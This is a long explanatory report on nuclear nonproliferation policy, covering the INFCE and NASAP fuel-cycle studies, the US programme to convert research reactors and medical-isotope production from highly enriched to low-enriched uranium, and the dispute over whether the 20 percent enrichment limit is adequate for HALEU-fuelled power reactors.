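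INFCE used the term "institutional measures" for arrangements such as multinational enrichment and reprocessing plants, international storage of plutonium and spent fuel, and a limit on the number of sensitive plants in the world. One reason for ranking these measures first follows from participants' view that the decision to build nuclear weapons was essentially political, and that the civilian fuel cycle was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to carry it out. A government can reverse an engineering choice inside its own plant, but if several countries own the plant, or an international body has custody of the plutonium, the government has to break openly with its partners to get the material. Institutional measures could also make fuel supplies more secure and save money, so countries had reasons to want them that were unrelated to proliferation.

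The ranking depended on institutions that mostly did not exist. INFCE admitted that multinational plants would be hard to set up and could spread sensitive technology among the partners. Three weeks after the final conference, GAO (1980) also reported that someone could divert enough material for a bomb from US federal reprocessing facilities and go undetected for a long time, and that effective international control of separated plutonium was lacking. INFCE was right that engineering could not replace political arrangements, but INFCE could not create those arrangements itself, and governments never agreed to set up the international plutonium store.

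The final communiqué did not mention the ranking. It stated that governments could and should take effective measures to minimize the danger of proliferation "without jeopardizing energy supplies or the development of nuclear energy". The participants had used nearly the same words when they first met in 1977.

### Plutonium recycling and research reactors

INFCE's findings on plutonium partly supported each side. It found that countries could safely store spent fuel for long periods and that burying it without reprocessing looked realistic. Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would bring a small economic advantage at best, though some countries valued it for energy independence. Breeders could bring a considerable economic advantage if their costs fell far enough.

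That conditional case for breeders depended on forecasts of rapid growth in nuclear power, which drew on estimates from IAEA member countries. INFCE forecast 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000. Even the US Energy Department's forecast of 550 to 750 gigawatts was far too high, since the whole world had about 350 gigawatts that year.

INFCE declined to say which fuel cycle carried the least proliferation risk. It concluded that no single judgement about the cycles' risks could be valid for both the present and the future, and that ranking the sensitive points within them would be arbitrary. Its breeder group estimated that in the long term the breeder fuel cycle posed no greater diversion problem than the once-through cycle. INFCE also described plutonium from commercial reactors as an unattractive route to weapons compared with a dedicated programme.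 Hanrahan's summary adds that the United States had declared such plutonium usable in weapons, and that no other nuclear-weapon state had disputed this.

INFCE's advice on research reactors was much clearer and more specific than anything it offered on plutonium. More than 150 research reactors, in over 35 countries, ran on HEU. INFCE recommended cutting enrichment preferably to 20 percent or less, which it called "a fully adequate isotope barrier", with 45 percent as an interim step for reactors that could not yet go lower. It estimated that at least 90 percent of research reactors could convert if developers succeeded with advanced fuels. Some twenty years later, NEI Magazine, a trade publication, quoted these passages and accused countries that still used HEU of violating INFCE's conclusions, though the participants had agreed in advance that the results would not be binding. Low enrichment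 is also effective against states, for the same reason that denaturing is, and it became the aim of a long conversion programme.

### The American study

The US government ran its own study in parallel, the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP). Seven national laboratories, 13 research organizations, ten companies and five universities prepared more than 50 studies for it. An outside panel that included utility executives and the environmental group NRDC reviewed the work. The U.S. Department of Energy did not need anyone else's agreement on the final report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980), and took sole responsibility for it.

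NASAP compared fuel cycles and favoured the once-through cycle, which American utilities already used. In passages that Hanrahan quotes, the department found this cycle more resistant to proliferation than any cycle that uses HEU or pure plutonium. It judged once-through systems vulnerable only to "the most sophisticated threats", and systems that recycled plutonium vulnerable to a wide range of threats.

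The department agreed with INFCE that the decision to get nuclear weapons is basically political, and acknowledged that every weapons programme until then had used material and facilities outside international safeguards. But it thought a civilian programme could still tempt governments, because such a programme gives them a legitimate reason to acquire most of what a weapons programme needs. Its example was Pakistan, whose deposed leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had reportedly said that he meant to get a weapons capability through a safeguarded reprocessing plant. The same passage also mentions reports that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant, which supports INFCE's point that a determined government that loses one route will look for another.

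### A defeat or a vindication?

Many Europeans thought Carter had lost. The European Commission concluded that the American search for radically new fuel cycles was not at all likely to produce the results its sponsors hoped for. It said INFCE had largely confirmed the European position of keeping plutonium recycling as an option, and it wanted future negotiations to respect each country's free choice of technology. The *Energy Policy* article also discussed how INFCE's recommendations differed from American policy.

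Hanrahan wrote his memo partly to rebut this reading. Advocates of reprocessing were telling the commissioners that the United States had agreed with the favourable passages in the reports, which he thought mischaracterized the results. He drafted a reply for the commissioners that quoted the chief American delegate, Ambassador Smith. Smith had said that no nation agreed with every statement and that the United States could still "prudently defer" a commitment to plutonium. The draft also listed the findings that suited Carter: storage was safe, burial was realistic, and recycling in ordinary reactors would save little.

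Both sides were quoting accurately. INFCE disappointed Carter's hope for a technical solution, since it found no new fuel cycle that would let countries use plutonium without the risk that their governments would turn it to weapons. But its findings largely supported his argument that most countries had no pressing need for plutonium. Hanrahan's draft claimed that INFCE's conclusions were consistent with NASAP's. That is true of the economics but not of the ranking of fuel cycles, which INFCE had refused to attempt. The participants ended with a shared set of technical findings, which a country with little uranium and a reprocessing plant under construction could read as permission to continue, and a country with plenty of uranium could read as a reason to wait.

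That left the question of how to control the plutonium that some countries were going to separate anyway. *Next steps after INFCE*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, set out two options for American policy: agree first on rules for when a country could take plutonium out of storage and what it could be used for, or first create an international body to control the plutonium. The centre doubted that governments would accept strict rules unless such a body made the final decisions.

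## Converting research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium

The US Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR) programme in 1978, before INFCE recommended low-enriched fuel for research reactors. The programme develops low-enriched fuels and helps operators convert to them, and its work has continued under several names. By September 2025 the department had converted 111 reactors and isotope plants or confirmed that they had closed. It has dealt with most of the easy cases, but the few reactors that use most of the highly enriched uranium still run on it.

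### How research reactors came to use HEU

Research reactors make neutrons rather than electricity. Physicists use neutron beams to study the structure of materials, engineers put metal samples beside the core to see how they age, and companies make radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Most of these users want a high neutron flux, meaning many neutrons passing through a given area each second, so designers keep the core compact. Uranium enriched to 93 percent suits a compact core because nearly every atom in it is uranium-235. In less enriched fuel, uranium-238 takes up room and absorbs neutrons.

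US export policy was more cautious at first. At the 1955 Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva, the United States offered other countries research reactors with fuel enriched to 20 percent, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). American reactors typically ran on weapon-grade uranium, and in 1958 the United States began to export HEU as well. Foreign operators switched to it, mainly for better performance. Much of the RERTR programme has therefore consisted of reversing this change. The Soviet Union also used weapon-grade uranium at home but limited its exports to 80 percent enrichment.

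These exports left bomb material at sites that were never meant to hold it securely. *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (Physics Today, 2016) notes that research reactors, especially those at universities, have lighter security than weapons facilities. Civilian HEU amounted to only about 60 tons in the mid-2010s, one-twentieth the size of military stocks, but the National Academies treated the worst-protected site as more important than the total because a thief needs only enough for one bomb. Governments could also be tempted to use their own reactor fuel for a weapon, as Iraq was in 1990.

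Better guards would also help, but they have to stay alert for as long as the HEU is there. The National Academies preferred elimination because it is permanent once complete. After conversion, a thief who steals fresh fuel gets uranium that needs further enrichment, which is probably beyond any group except a state. (Whether fuel just under 20 percent is safe enough is a separate dispute.)

### Fitting the same uranium-235 into the same space

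A typical research reactor fuel plate has a thin layer of uranium-bearing material between two sheets of aluminium. What matters most for the reactor is how much uranium-235 that layer contains:

uranium-235 per cubic centimetre = uranium density × enrichment

Uranium density here means the grams of uranium, of all isotopes, in each cubic centimetre of the fuel layer. If an operator replaces fuel enriched to 93 percent with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent limit, and keeps the plates the same size, the new fuel needs 93 ÷ 19.75, or about 4.7 times, the uranium density to hold the same amount of uranium-235.

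In practice, a converted core needs somewhat more uranium-235 than the original to run for as long, because the new fuel contains more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. Each gram of uranium-235 in the new fuel comes with about four grams of uranium-238, compared with less than a tenth of a gram in the old fuel. How much more uranium-235 the core needs depends on the reactor. If it needs 15 percent more, the density of uranium in the fuel has to rise by a factor of about 5.4.

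A reactor whose HEU fuel has a uranium density of 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre needs an LEU fuel of about 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre, which manufacturers have been able to make since the 1980s. A reactor that starts at 1.6 grams would need about 8.7 grams, and no LEU fuel of that density was available when the programme began or for decades afterwards.

An operator can fit somewhat more uranium into the core by using thicker fuel layers or rearranging the plates. Enlarging the core would make conversion much easier, but it would spread the neutrons over a larger volume and reduce the flux. A larger core may also not fit inside an existing reactor vessel.

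### From aluminide to uranium-molybdenum

The programme has therefore spent most of its effort on packing more uranium into the fuel. The table shows the approximate uranium density each type of fuel can reach, in grams per cubic centimetre. The last column divides that density by 4.7 to give the highest uranium density of 93 percent enriched fuel that each type could replace, before any margin for uranium-238.

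| Fuel | Uranium density | Densest 93 percent fuel it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide powder in aluminium | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Uranium silicide powder in aluminium | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminium | about 8 | 1.7 |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | about 15.5 | 3.3 |

Many reactors in the 1970s used fuel made with aluminide, a compound of uranium and aluminium, at densities of up to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Engineers raised this to 2.3 by packing in more aluminide powder, which was enough to convert some low-powered reactors. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor became the conversion programme's demonstration in 1981.

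Silicide, a compound of uranium and silicon, holds more uranium per unit volume than earlier research reactor fuels. The NRC approved it for research reactors in 1988 at a density of 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and it became the standard fuel for conversions. The programme had considered using 45 percent enriched fuel as an intermediate step for demanding reactors, as INFCE recommended, but decided that silicide made this unnecessary. It expected every reactor to convert to LEU soon, which the National Academies called "unfortunately overly optimistic".

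The most powerful research reactors needed a denser fuel, so developers turned to an alloy of uranium with about 7 to 10 percent molybdenum. Pure uranium metal swells and distorts badly in a reactor, and the molybdenum makes it more stable. Developers first dispersed particles of the alloy in aluminium, as they had done with silicide. In tests in the early 2000s, some of the fuel plates swelled badly because the alloy had reacted with the aluminium, forming a material that did not hold fission gases well. It took researchers years to reduce the reaction by adding silicon to the aluminium and coating the particles.

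The American programme then concentrated on monolithic fuel, which replaces the particles with a solid foil. A foil holds nearly twice as much uranium and touches far less aluminium, and a thin layer of zirconium separates the two metals. But a foil is much harder to make than a pressed powder, because the manufacturer has to roll a heavy alloy to an even thickness and bond it to its cladding well enough to survive years of intense radiation.

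In 2009 the department planned to qualify the particle fuel (show regulators that it performs safely) by 2010 and the foil by 2011. By 2015 the target for the foil had moved to 2022. The National Academies attributed part of the delay to manufacturing difficulties and unexpected failures in irradiation tests.

Alan Kuperman, who ran a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas at Austin, also blamed mismanagement. He told Physics Today that the department had spent many years on fuels that nobody could manufacture. Peter Hanlon of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department that runs the programme, said more money would not have helped because the tests take a fixed time. Both may be right, since irradiation is slow and a wrong choice of fuel means starting again. The department had also planned to use the foil fuel in all the American reactors,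 an approach it called "one-for-all", so one failed test could delay every conversion.

NNSA has since sent the NRC a preliminary report on how the foil behaves in a reactor, according to NEI Magazine. *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* (Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2024) reported that preliminary designs for foil fuel elements were complete.

Uranium-molybdenum has also been used in a different form at a working facility. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) reports that two cores of a critical assembly at Kyoto University had converted to it. South Korean researchers turned the alloy into powder, which the French company Framatome pressed and encased in aluminium. But a critical assembly runs at almost no power, because physicists use it to study how chain reactions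 behave in different arrangements of fuel. The Kyoto conversion therefore provides little evidence about whether the foil will survive in a powerful reactor.

### Why operators agreed

Conversion offers little to a reactor's operator, who has to redo the safety analysis, get a new licence and possibly accept a lower neutron flux. The main benefit is a lower risk of a nuclear explosion somewhere else. The United States therefore relied on supply restrictions, money and an offer to take away spent fuel to persuade operators to convert.

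RERTR began with foreign reactors that used American HEU and aimed to end HEU exports to them. In 1992 Congress restricted these exports through an amendment to the Energy Policy Act, sponsored by Representative Charles Schumer. The NRC could approve an export of HEU for a foreign reactor only if no suitable LEU fuel existed, the operator promised to switch when one became available, and the United States was developing one for that reactor. Operators could therefore keep running their reactors while they waited for a suitable fuel, but they could not postpone conversion indefinitely.

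NNSA still supplies both HEU and LEU to research reactors in the United States and abroad, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The LEU is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Because the United States can refuse to supply HEU and offer LEU instead, operators who depend on American fuel have a strong reason to convert, though those who can buy HEU from Russia have less.

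It was awkward for the US conversion programme to ask foreign operators to give up highly enriched uranium (HEU) while American universities kept using it. By the mid-1980s the programme covered about 28 domestic reactors as well as 42 foreign ones. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required the reactors it licensed to convert, but only if a suitable fuel existed and the federal government paid. The more powerful licensed reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had no suitable fuel, so they could legally keep using HEU. Other university reactors could generally convert under these terms.

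Many operators also had pools full of spent fuel and nowhere to send it. The United States had taken back the fuel it supplied, but let the arrangement lapse in the late 1980s. In 1996 it began accepting fuel again, explicitly as an incentive to convert. It later helped send Soviet-supplied fuel back to Russia, and in December 2014 the two countries returned 37 kilograms of HEU from Kazakhstan despite their worsening relations. In poorer countries, NNSA could also offer replacement fuel or other help.

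The Nuclear Security Summits, held from 2010 to 2016, added political pressure to convert reactors because leaders wanted something to announce. A president who has promised to give up HEU has a reason to overrule a reactor director who is reluctant to convert. The National Academies thought the end of the summits suggested that American interest was waning.

### Medical isotopes

Research reactors also used HEU to make molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m, an isotope that doctors use to diagnose heart disease and cancer. Half of a batch of molybdenum-99 decays in less than three days, so hospitals cannot stockpile it and need new supplies every week. Producers put small pieces of uranium, called targets, into a reactor for several days, and fission in the targets produces the molybdenum-99.

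For decades the targets were made of HEU. Only a few percent of their uranium-235 splits during irradiation, so the remaining uranium is still HEU. The waste also loses its radioactivity faster than reactor fuel that has spent months in a core, which makes it easier to steal as it ages. Converting the targets poses the same problem as converting fuel. LEU targets of the same size and density contain much less uranium-235, so producers had to develop denser targets or irradiate and process more of them.

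Medical isotope producers worried about cost and interruptions to supply, and in 2005 they persuaded Congress to relax the 1992 restriction for isotope production in five countries. But in 2012 Congress passed a law to end HEU exports for medical isotopes once enough could be made without HEU. The ban took effect in January 2022. By then Canada's large producer had stopped production and South African and Dutch producers had converted. The main Belgian producer finished converting in 2023. All the major producers now use LEU targets, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*.

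The large suppliers of molybdenum-99 stopped using HEU targets without causing a lasting shortage, which is one of the programme's most complete successes. But the targets are separate from the reactor's fuel. Belgium's BR2 reactor, which makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, still runs on HEU.

### Counting conversions and closures

NNSA's headline about Kyoto called it the "111th reactor conversion", but the article says 111 reactors had converted or closed. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* uses the same total and includes isotope plants. The RERTR Program counts conversions and closures separately on its website, as does the IAEA in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*.

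| Count | Converted | Shut down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Today, from NNSA, early 2016 | 68 | 26 | 94, plus one isotope plant |
| World Nuclear News, from the IAEA | 71 | 28 | 99 |
| RERTR Program | more than 70 | nearly 30 | about 100 |
| Department of Energy, September 2024 | not separated | not separated | 109, including isotope plants |
| Department of Energy, September 2025 | not separated | not separated | 111, including isotope plants |

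These figures are compatible once closures and isotope plants are separated from conversions. If the department and the IAEA count the same reactors, the 111 include at least 28 closures and at least one isotope plant, which leaves between 71 and 82 conversions.

The distinction between conversions and closures matters because the programme caused very few of the closures. Most of those reactors shut because they were obsolete, had run out of work or cost too much, according to the National Academies. Counting closures also made the programme look faster than it was. RERTR left them out of its totals, but its successor, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, included them from 2004, so the total began to rise more quickly. Between 2009 and 2014 the initiative recorded only nine conversions. The National Academies list 17 closures for the same years, although their text gives 19. Two of the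 17 were the reactors of a Russian icebreaker, the *Rossiya*.

A converted reactor may still have HEU on site. The US Department of Energy counts a reactor as converted once the operator loads one LEU fuel assembly, and replacing the rest can take years. Michigan's Ford reactor counted as converted in 1981 but kept its spent HEU until October 1987, so the risk of theft hardly changed for almost six years. The National Academies recommended reporting partial conversions, full conversions and closures separately, along with the amount of HEU removed. The department's latest budget documents still combine conversions and closures.

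Kilograms are a better measure of risk, though still a rough one. By the end of 2014, the return programmes had removed 1,264 kilograms of American-origin HEU and 2,121 kilograms of Russian-origin HEU. A separate effort had removed 1,825 kilograms of HEU and plutonium that neither programme covered, bringing the total to about 5,200 kilograms. NNSA has since raised its figure to more than 7,000. The IAEA's figure of almost 3,500 kilograms is close to the sum of the two fuel-return programmes in 2014. That much HEU is at most about 140 significant quantities, and probably far fewer because much of the Soviet-supplied fuel was well below weapon grade.

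Some conversions removed very little HEU. The small Chinese-designed reactors in Ghana and Nigeria each held only about a kilogram, but a critical assembly can hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. Because a critical assembly consumes almost none of its fuel, the fuel never becomes radioactive enough to deter a thief. In 2016 the United States finished removing more than 500 kilograms of HEU and separated plutonium from one such assembly in Japan.

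A small country may have all its HEU in one reactor. Removing that fuel leaves its government with no HEU to guard. Switzerland and Jamaica gave up their last HEU in 2015. Nigeria followed in 2018, and NNSA counted it as the 33rd country, in addition to Taiwan, to be cleared of HEU. Norway may be next. The Department of Energy plans to send it a mobile system to dilute its remaining HEU to LEU, so Norway can dispose of the material without shipping it abroad.

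The programme has also changed the fuel that new reactors use. The National Academies examined the IAEA's list of planned research reactors in 2015 and knew of none that would use HEU. France's Jules Horowitz reactor, already under construction, was an exception because its builders expected to need HEU until a denser fuel was ready.

### The American reactors

In 2015, experts at a meeting in Vienna agreed on a list of 72 civilian research reactors that used highly enriched uranium (HEU) or were going to. The National Academies added two that year, for a total of 74. The IAEA's more recent figure is also 72, so it may repeat the Vienna list. Several of those reactors have since converted to low-enriched uranium.

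Seven of the 74 accounted for about 80 percent of the HEU that civilian research reactors consumed each year. These are the National Academies' estimates:

| Reactor | Country | HEU used per year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor | United States | 120 kg |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | United States | 80 kg |
| MIR.M1 | Russia | 62 kg |
| High-flux reactor at the Institut Laue–Langevin | France | 55 kg |
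| FRM II | Germany | 38 kg |
| BR2 | Belgium | 29 kg |
| University of Missouri Research Reactor | United States | 24 kg |

Together the seven used about 410 kilograms a year, which implies a world total of roughly 510. At that rate, research reactors used as much HEU in about ten years as the removal programmes had collected by 2014. The two quantities pose different risks, because spent fuel in an American national laboratory is much harder to steal than fresh fuel in a poorly guarded institute. Still, the comparison shows that the number of conversions is a poor measure of HEU use. The three American reactors in the table accounted for more than 40 percent of the total.

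Six American facilities are waiting to convert: the Advanced Test Reactor and its critical assembly in Idaho, the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee, and the reactors at MIT, Missouri and NIST. MIT's uses only about 3 kilograms of HEU a year. Their dates have slipped along with those of the wider programme:

| Year of report | Reactors to convert or close worldwide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 105 | 2014 |
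| 2009 | 129 | 2018 |
| 2011 | 200 | 2020 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 |

The longer list explains some of the delay, but the deadline moved back by 15 years after 2011, when the list had stopped growing. In 2016 officials expected to convert the American reactors between 2026 and 2032, starting with Missouri and finishing with the High Flux Isotope Reactor. An advisory committee later recommended a new pressure vessel and LEU fuel for that reactor, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Report weighs prospects for aging High Flux Isotope Reactor* (2020).

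In 2025 the Department of Energy proposed ending its project to convert the six reactors, citing national security work of higher priority. It requested no new money for the project and planned to use what was left from earlier years to finish tests and record the data. The project would have ended after most of the research was done but before any reactor was converted. Congress rejected the proposal and provided $143 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with the $63 million the department had requested. The department expects to spend the extra money for these reactors through 2027.

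In June 2026 the NRC and NNSA held a two-day meeting on how to qualify the fuel and convert the MIT, NIST and Missouri reactors, according to the NRC's announcement, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). The project continues, but none of the six reactors has converted.

### The proposal for an interim fuel

In 2016 the National Academies suggested that the American reactors could reduce the risk in the meantime by switching to silicide fuel enriched to 45 percent, and then to LEU when the foil was ready. Lowering the enrichment from 93 to 45 percent requires only about 2.1 times the uranium density, so silicide at 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre can replace 93 percent fuel of up to about 2.3 grams per cubic centimetre, before any margin. The National Academies concluded that all six facilities could use the 45 percent fuel with no loss of performance.

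Kuperman thought the idea would undermine the campaign against HEU. He told Physics Today that operators would not want to change fuel twice and might stay at 45 percent enrichment, and that designers of new reactors might adopt the interim fuel too. He also pointed out that the US Navy had just begun to study LEU for its ships and would not choose a lower enrichment than research reactors used.

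His objection about precedent is serious. The 20 percent limit is useful partly because it is simple and nearly everyone accepts it, and a country that asked others to observe it while moving its own reactors to 45 percent would have had to justify the difference. But those reactors were already using 93 percent fuel. Uranium at 45 percent is still HEU, but a bomb-maker would need much more of it than of 93 percent uranium, and the Energy Department rates material below 50 percent as less attractive for weapons.

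The case for the interim fuel looks stronger than it did ten years ago, because the wait for LEU has been as long as the National Academies feared. Switching to 45 percent enriched fuel would still have taken time, since each reactor would have needed a new safety analysis, done partly by the same people who were preparing for LEU. The programme has kept to a single switch, directly to LEU, and the six facilities have continued to use weapon-grade fuel while they wait.

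### FRM II and BR2

Germany's FRM II, near Munich, opened in the mid-2000s, about 25 years after the campaign against HEU began. Its designers used silicide fuel, which the RERTR programme had developed to replace HEU, but enriched the uranium to 93 percent to make the core exceptionally compact. The United States opposed the design and would not supply the HEU, so Germany bought it from Russia.

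The reactor's licence required it to move to 50 percent enrichment or less by the end of 2010. The German and Bavarian governments postponed this to 2018, and the reactor missed that date as well. It is so difficult to convert because LEU fuel would have to hold much more uranium in the same space. Some of its current fuel contains 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and an LEU version would need about 14 grams before any margin, a density that only the solid foil reaches.

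In November 2026 Framatome announced that it had made the first two full-size foil plates for FRM-II, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). It made them from depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, to test the manufacturing process. The next step is to make a test assembly with LEU and irradiate it in 2028, so the reactor is still years away from conversion.

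Belgium's BR2 is much closer to conversion. Its engineers stopped waiting for uranium-molybdenum fuel and chose a denser silicide fuel, with 5.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The reactor runs in seven 30-day cycles a year, and its operators can rearrange the core between cycles to suit different experiments. They had to show that the new fuel would be safe across this range of uses. Specialists from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago have worked with them for a decade.

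The Belgian research centre SCK CEN has submitted its safety assessment for converting the BR2 reactor, and the national regulator must now approve it. SCK CEN hopes for approval in 2027 and plans to begin the conversion soon afterwards (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*). BR2 uses about 29 kilograms of HEU a year, so converting it would save more HEU annually than Ghana's and Nigeria's reactors ever held. The larger French reactor in Grenoble is further from conversion. In 2016 NNSA expected to finish both conversions by 2035.

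### Russia

Russia had more HEU-fuelled research reactors than any other country, with 32 of the 74 on the National Academies' list. Physics Today gives Russia's total as 41, perhaps because it includes reactors that the list leaves out as military.

The Soviet Union began its own conversion programme in 1980, after INFCE. It gradually moved the reactors it had supplied abroad from 80 percent enriched fuel to 36 percent, and by the late 1980s it had adopted the 20 percent target. Physics Today reports that Russia has converted all the reactors it installed outside the former Soviet Union. North Korea's seems to be an exception, since it is still on the National Academies' list.

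Russia has made much less progress at home. American and Russian scientists found that most of the country's reactors could be converted, and a small one called ARGUS was converted in 2014. They planned to convert four more, but put the work on hold as relations between the governments deteriorated. Even before that, the Russian government did not consider domestic conversion a priority. It also restarted HEU production on a small scale and continued to supply weapon-grade uranium to some foreign customers, which weakened the American threat to withhold fuel.

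## Whether the 20 percent enrichment limit is low enough

The campaign to convert research reactors treats uranium enriched to 19.75 percent as acceptable and uranium enriched to 20 percent as bomb material. Few people object to this limit for a reactor that holds a few kilograms of fuel. But companies now want to build power reactors that would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of uranium just under the limit. In 2024 five specialists argued that a bomb-maker could use that much uranium without enriching it further. The American Nuclear Society rejected their proposals, and the US government said it was planning a study, which does not appear to have been published.

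### Where the limit came from

The limit goes back to 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors under the Atoms for Peace programme. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied how useful uranium of different enrichments would be for a bomb. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, then wrote a memorandum proposing limits on the fuel. The historian Andrew Brown later found the memorandum in the National Archives, and *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) analyses its reasoning.

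The commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was useless for weapons in any quantity, according to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), whose article in *Science* started the current dispute. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of up to 20 percent anyway, partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but it required that the quantity stay too small for a weapon. It therefore considered uranium just under 20 percent safe only in small amounts.

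The United States soon ignored both limits and exported weapon-grade fuel, as an *Editors' Note* in *Science & Global Security* recounts. The commission also dropped the limit on quantity when, after a new study in the mid-1960s, it exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20 percent from its security rules for domestic users. In 1979 its successor, the NRC, adopted 20 percent as the lowest enrichment it considered usable in weapons. Moore's *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, also set the boundary for direct-use uranium at 20 percent.

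The reasons for dropping the quantity limit are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw no need for it. A single research reactor held too little of this uranium for a bomb, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. The commission had also taken advice from a panel of industry representatives who expected the world's reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material. Weapon designers apparently still thought the uranium was usable in weapons. J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973, told Congress in 1984 that this was true down to 10 percent enrichment.

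### Reactors that would hold tonnes

Kemp and colleagues use the term high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) only for uranium enriched above 10 percent, rather than above 5 percent, because the dispute is about enrichment above 10 percent.

Reactor designers like HALEU because the extra uranium-235 eases almost every constraint they face. Some very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they could not start without HALEU. As Maize explains in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, higher enrichment also makes fuel last longer, which improves the economics. Most designers choose 19.75 percent because going higher would mean using HEU, which causes political trouble, so the 20 percent limit has become a target. Lyman told Maize that the fuel for Natrium, a reactor from Bill Gates's company TerraPower, would average 18.5 percent, and that Oklo's small Aurora reactor would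 use 19.75 percent.

The US government is paying for much of this. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, asked it to make more than 100 tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Congress later provided $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies and another $2.72 billion for enriched uranium in general. The government is also covering half the cost of the Natrium reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Kemmerer, Wyoming, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). By 2024 the energy and defence departments were funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

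### The case for a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues, who included the hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin, concluded from unclassified information that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that a single power reactor might contain enough of it. They accepted that designing such a weapon would be difficult but saw no convincing reason to think it impossible.

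If they are right, HALEU lacks the main protection that low enrichment is supposed to give. A thief who stole enough fresh fuel, or a government that had imported it for its power stations, would not need an enrichment plant to make a bomb, and most governments don't have one. Kemp and colleagues warned that countries with HALEU reactors would be "only days away from a bomb", too little time for anyone else to react.

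They proposed keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent, which would roughly restore the boundary that the Atomic Energy Commission identified in 1954. They argued that many designs could still go ahead with only modest economic consequences, citing an Idaho National Laboratory report co-written by Charles Forsberg, a nuclear engineer who has since argued that some HALEU fuel needs no extra security.

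The article recommends guarding the fuel like HEU if companies keep using higher enrichments. Security rules sort nuclear material into three categories. Category I covers bomb quantities of plutonium and HEU, and guards must be able to prevent their theft. HALEU enriched above 10 percent is at most Category II, however much there is, and the aim there is to detect a theft early. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, suggested applying Category I protection to any stock of HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235. That is roughly 100 kilograms of fuel at 19.75 percent, so nearly every planned HALEU power reactor would need Category I protection.

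Both proposals depend on a technical question that outsiders cannot settle, so Kemp and colleagues also asked Congress to order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts. They wanted an independent body with security clearances to review the study, because the Department of Energy was subsidising HALEU and so had a conflict of interest.

### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It credited the IAEA's safeguards for this record and called the "days away" claim inflammatory and unsupported. The society also argued that building an explosive from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel.

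The 60-year record is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the reactors involved held too little HALEU for a bomb, as Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel pointed out in their reply in *Science* in January 2025. IAEA inspectors also do not guard nuclear material, so their record is little evidence about the risk of theft. The society had a stronger case against the "days away" claim. A government that had secretly finished and tested everything except the uranium might need only days, but the article did not show that an ordinary buyer of reactor fuel would be close to that point.

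The society's other main objection was that the United States should not redefine weapon-usable uranium by itself. It said a domestic limit that contradicted the international one would make it harder for the United States and its allies to cooperate on non-proliferation. Kemp and his co-authors answered that each country is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that American studies had shaped the international standards. The history of the 20 percent line supports them on the second point. Still, a purely American limit would do little about HALEU that other countries make and sell. Britain announced subsidies for HALEU production in January 2024, and France was looking into making it.

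Both sides cited a 2023 National Academies report on advanced reactors. It found that wider use of HALEU could increase the risks of proliferation and theft, because more sites would hold it and more states would make it. The report recommended that NNSA assess those risks and that the government foster an international effort to address them, but it did not call for a lower limit.

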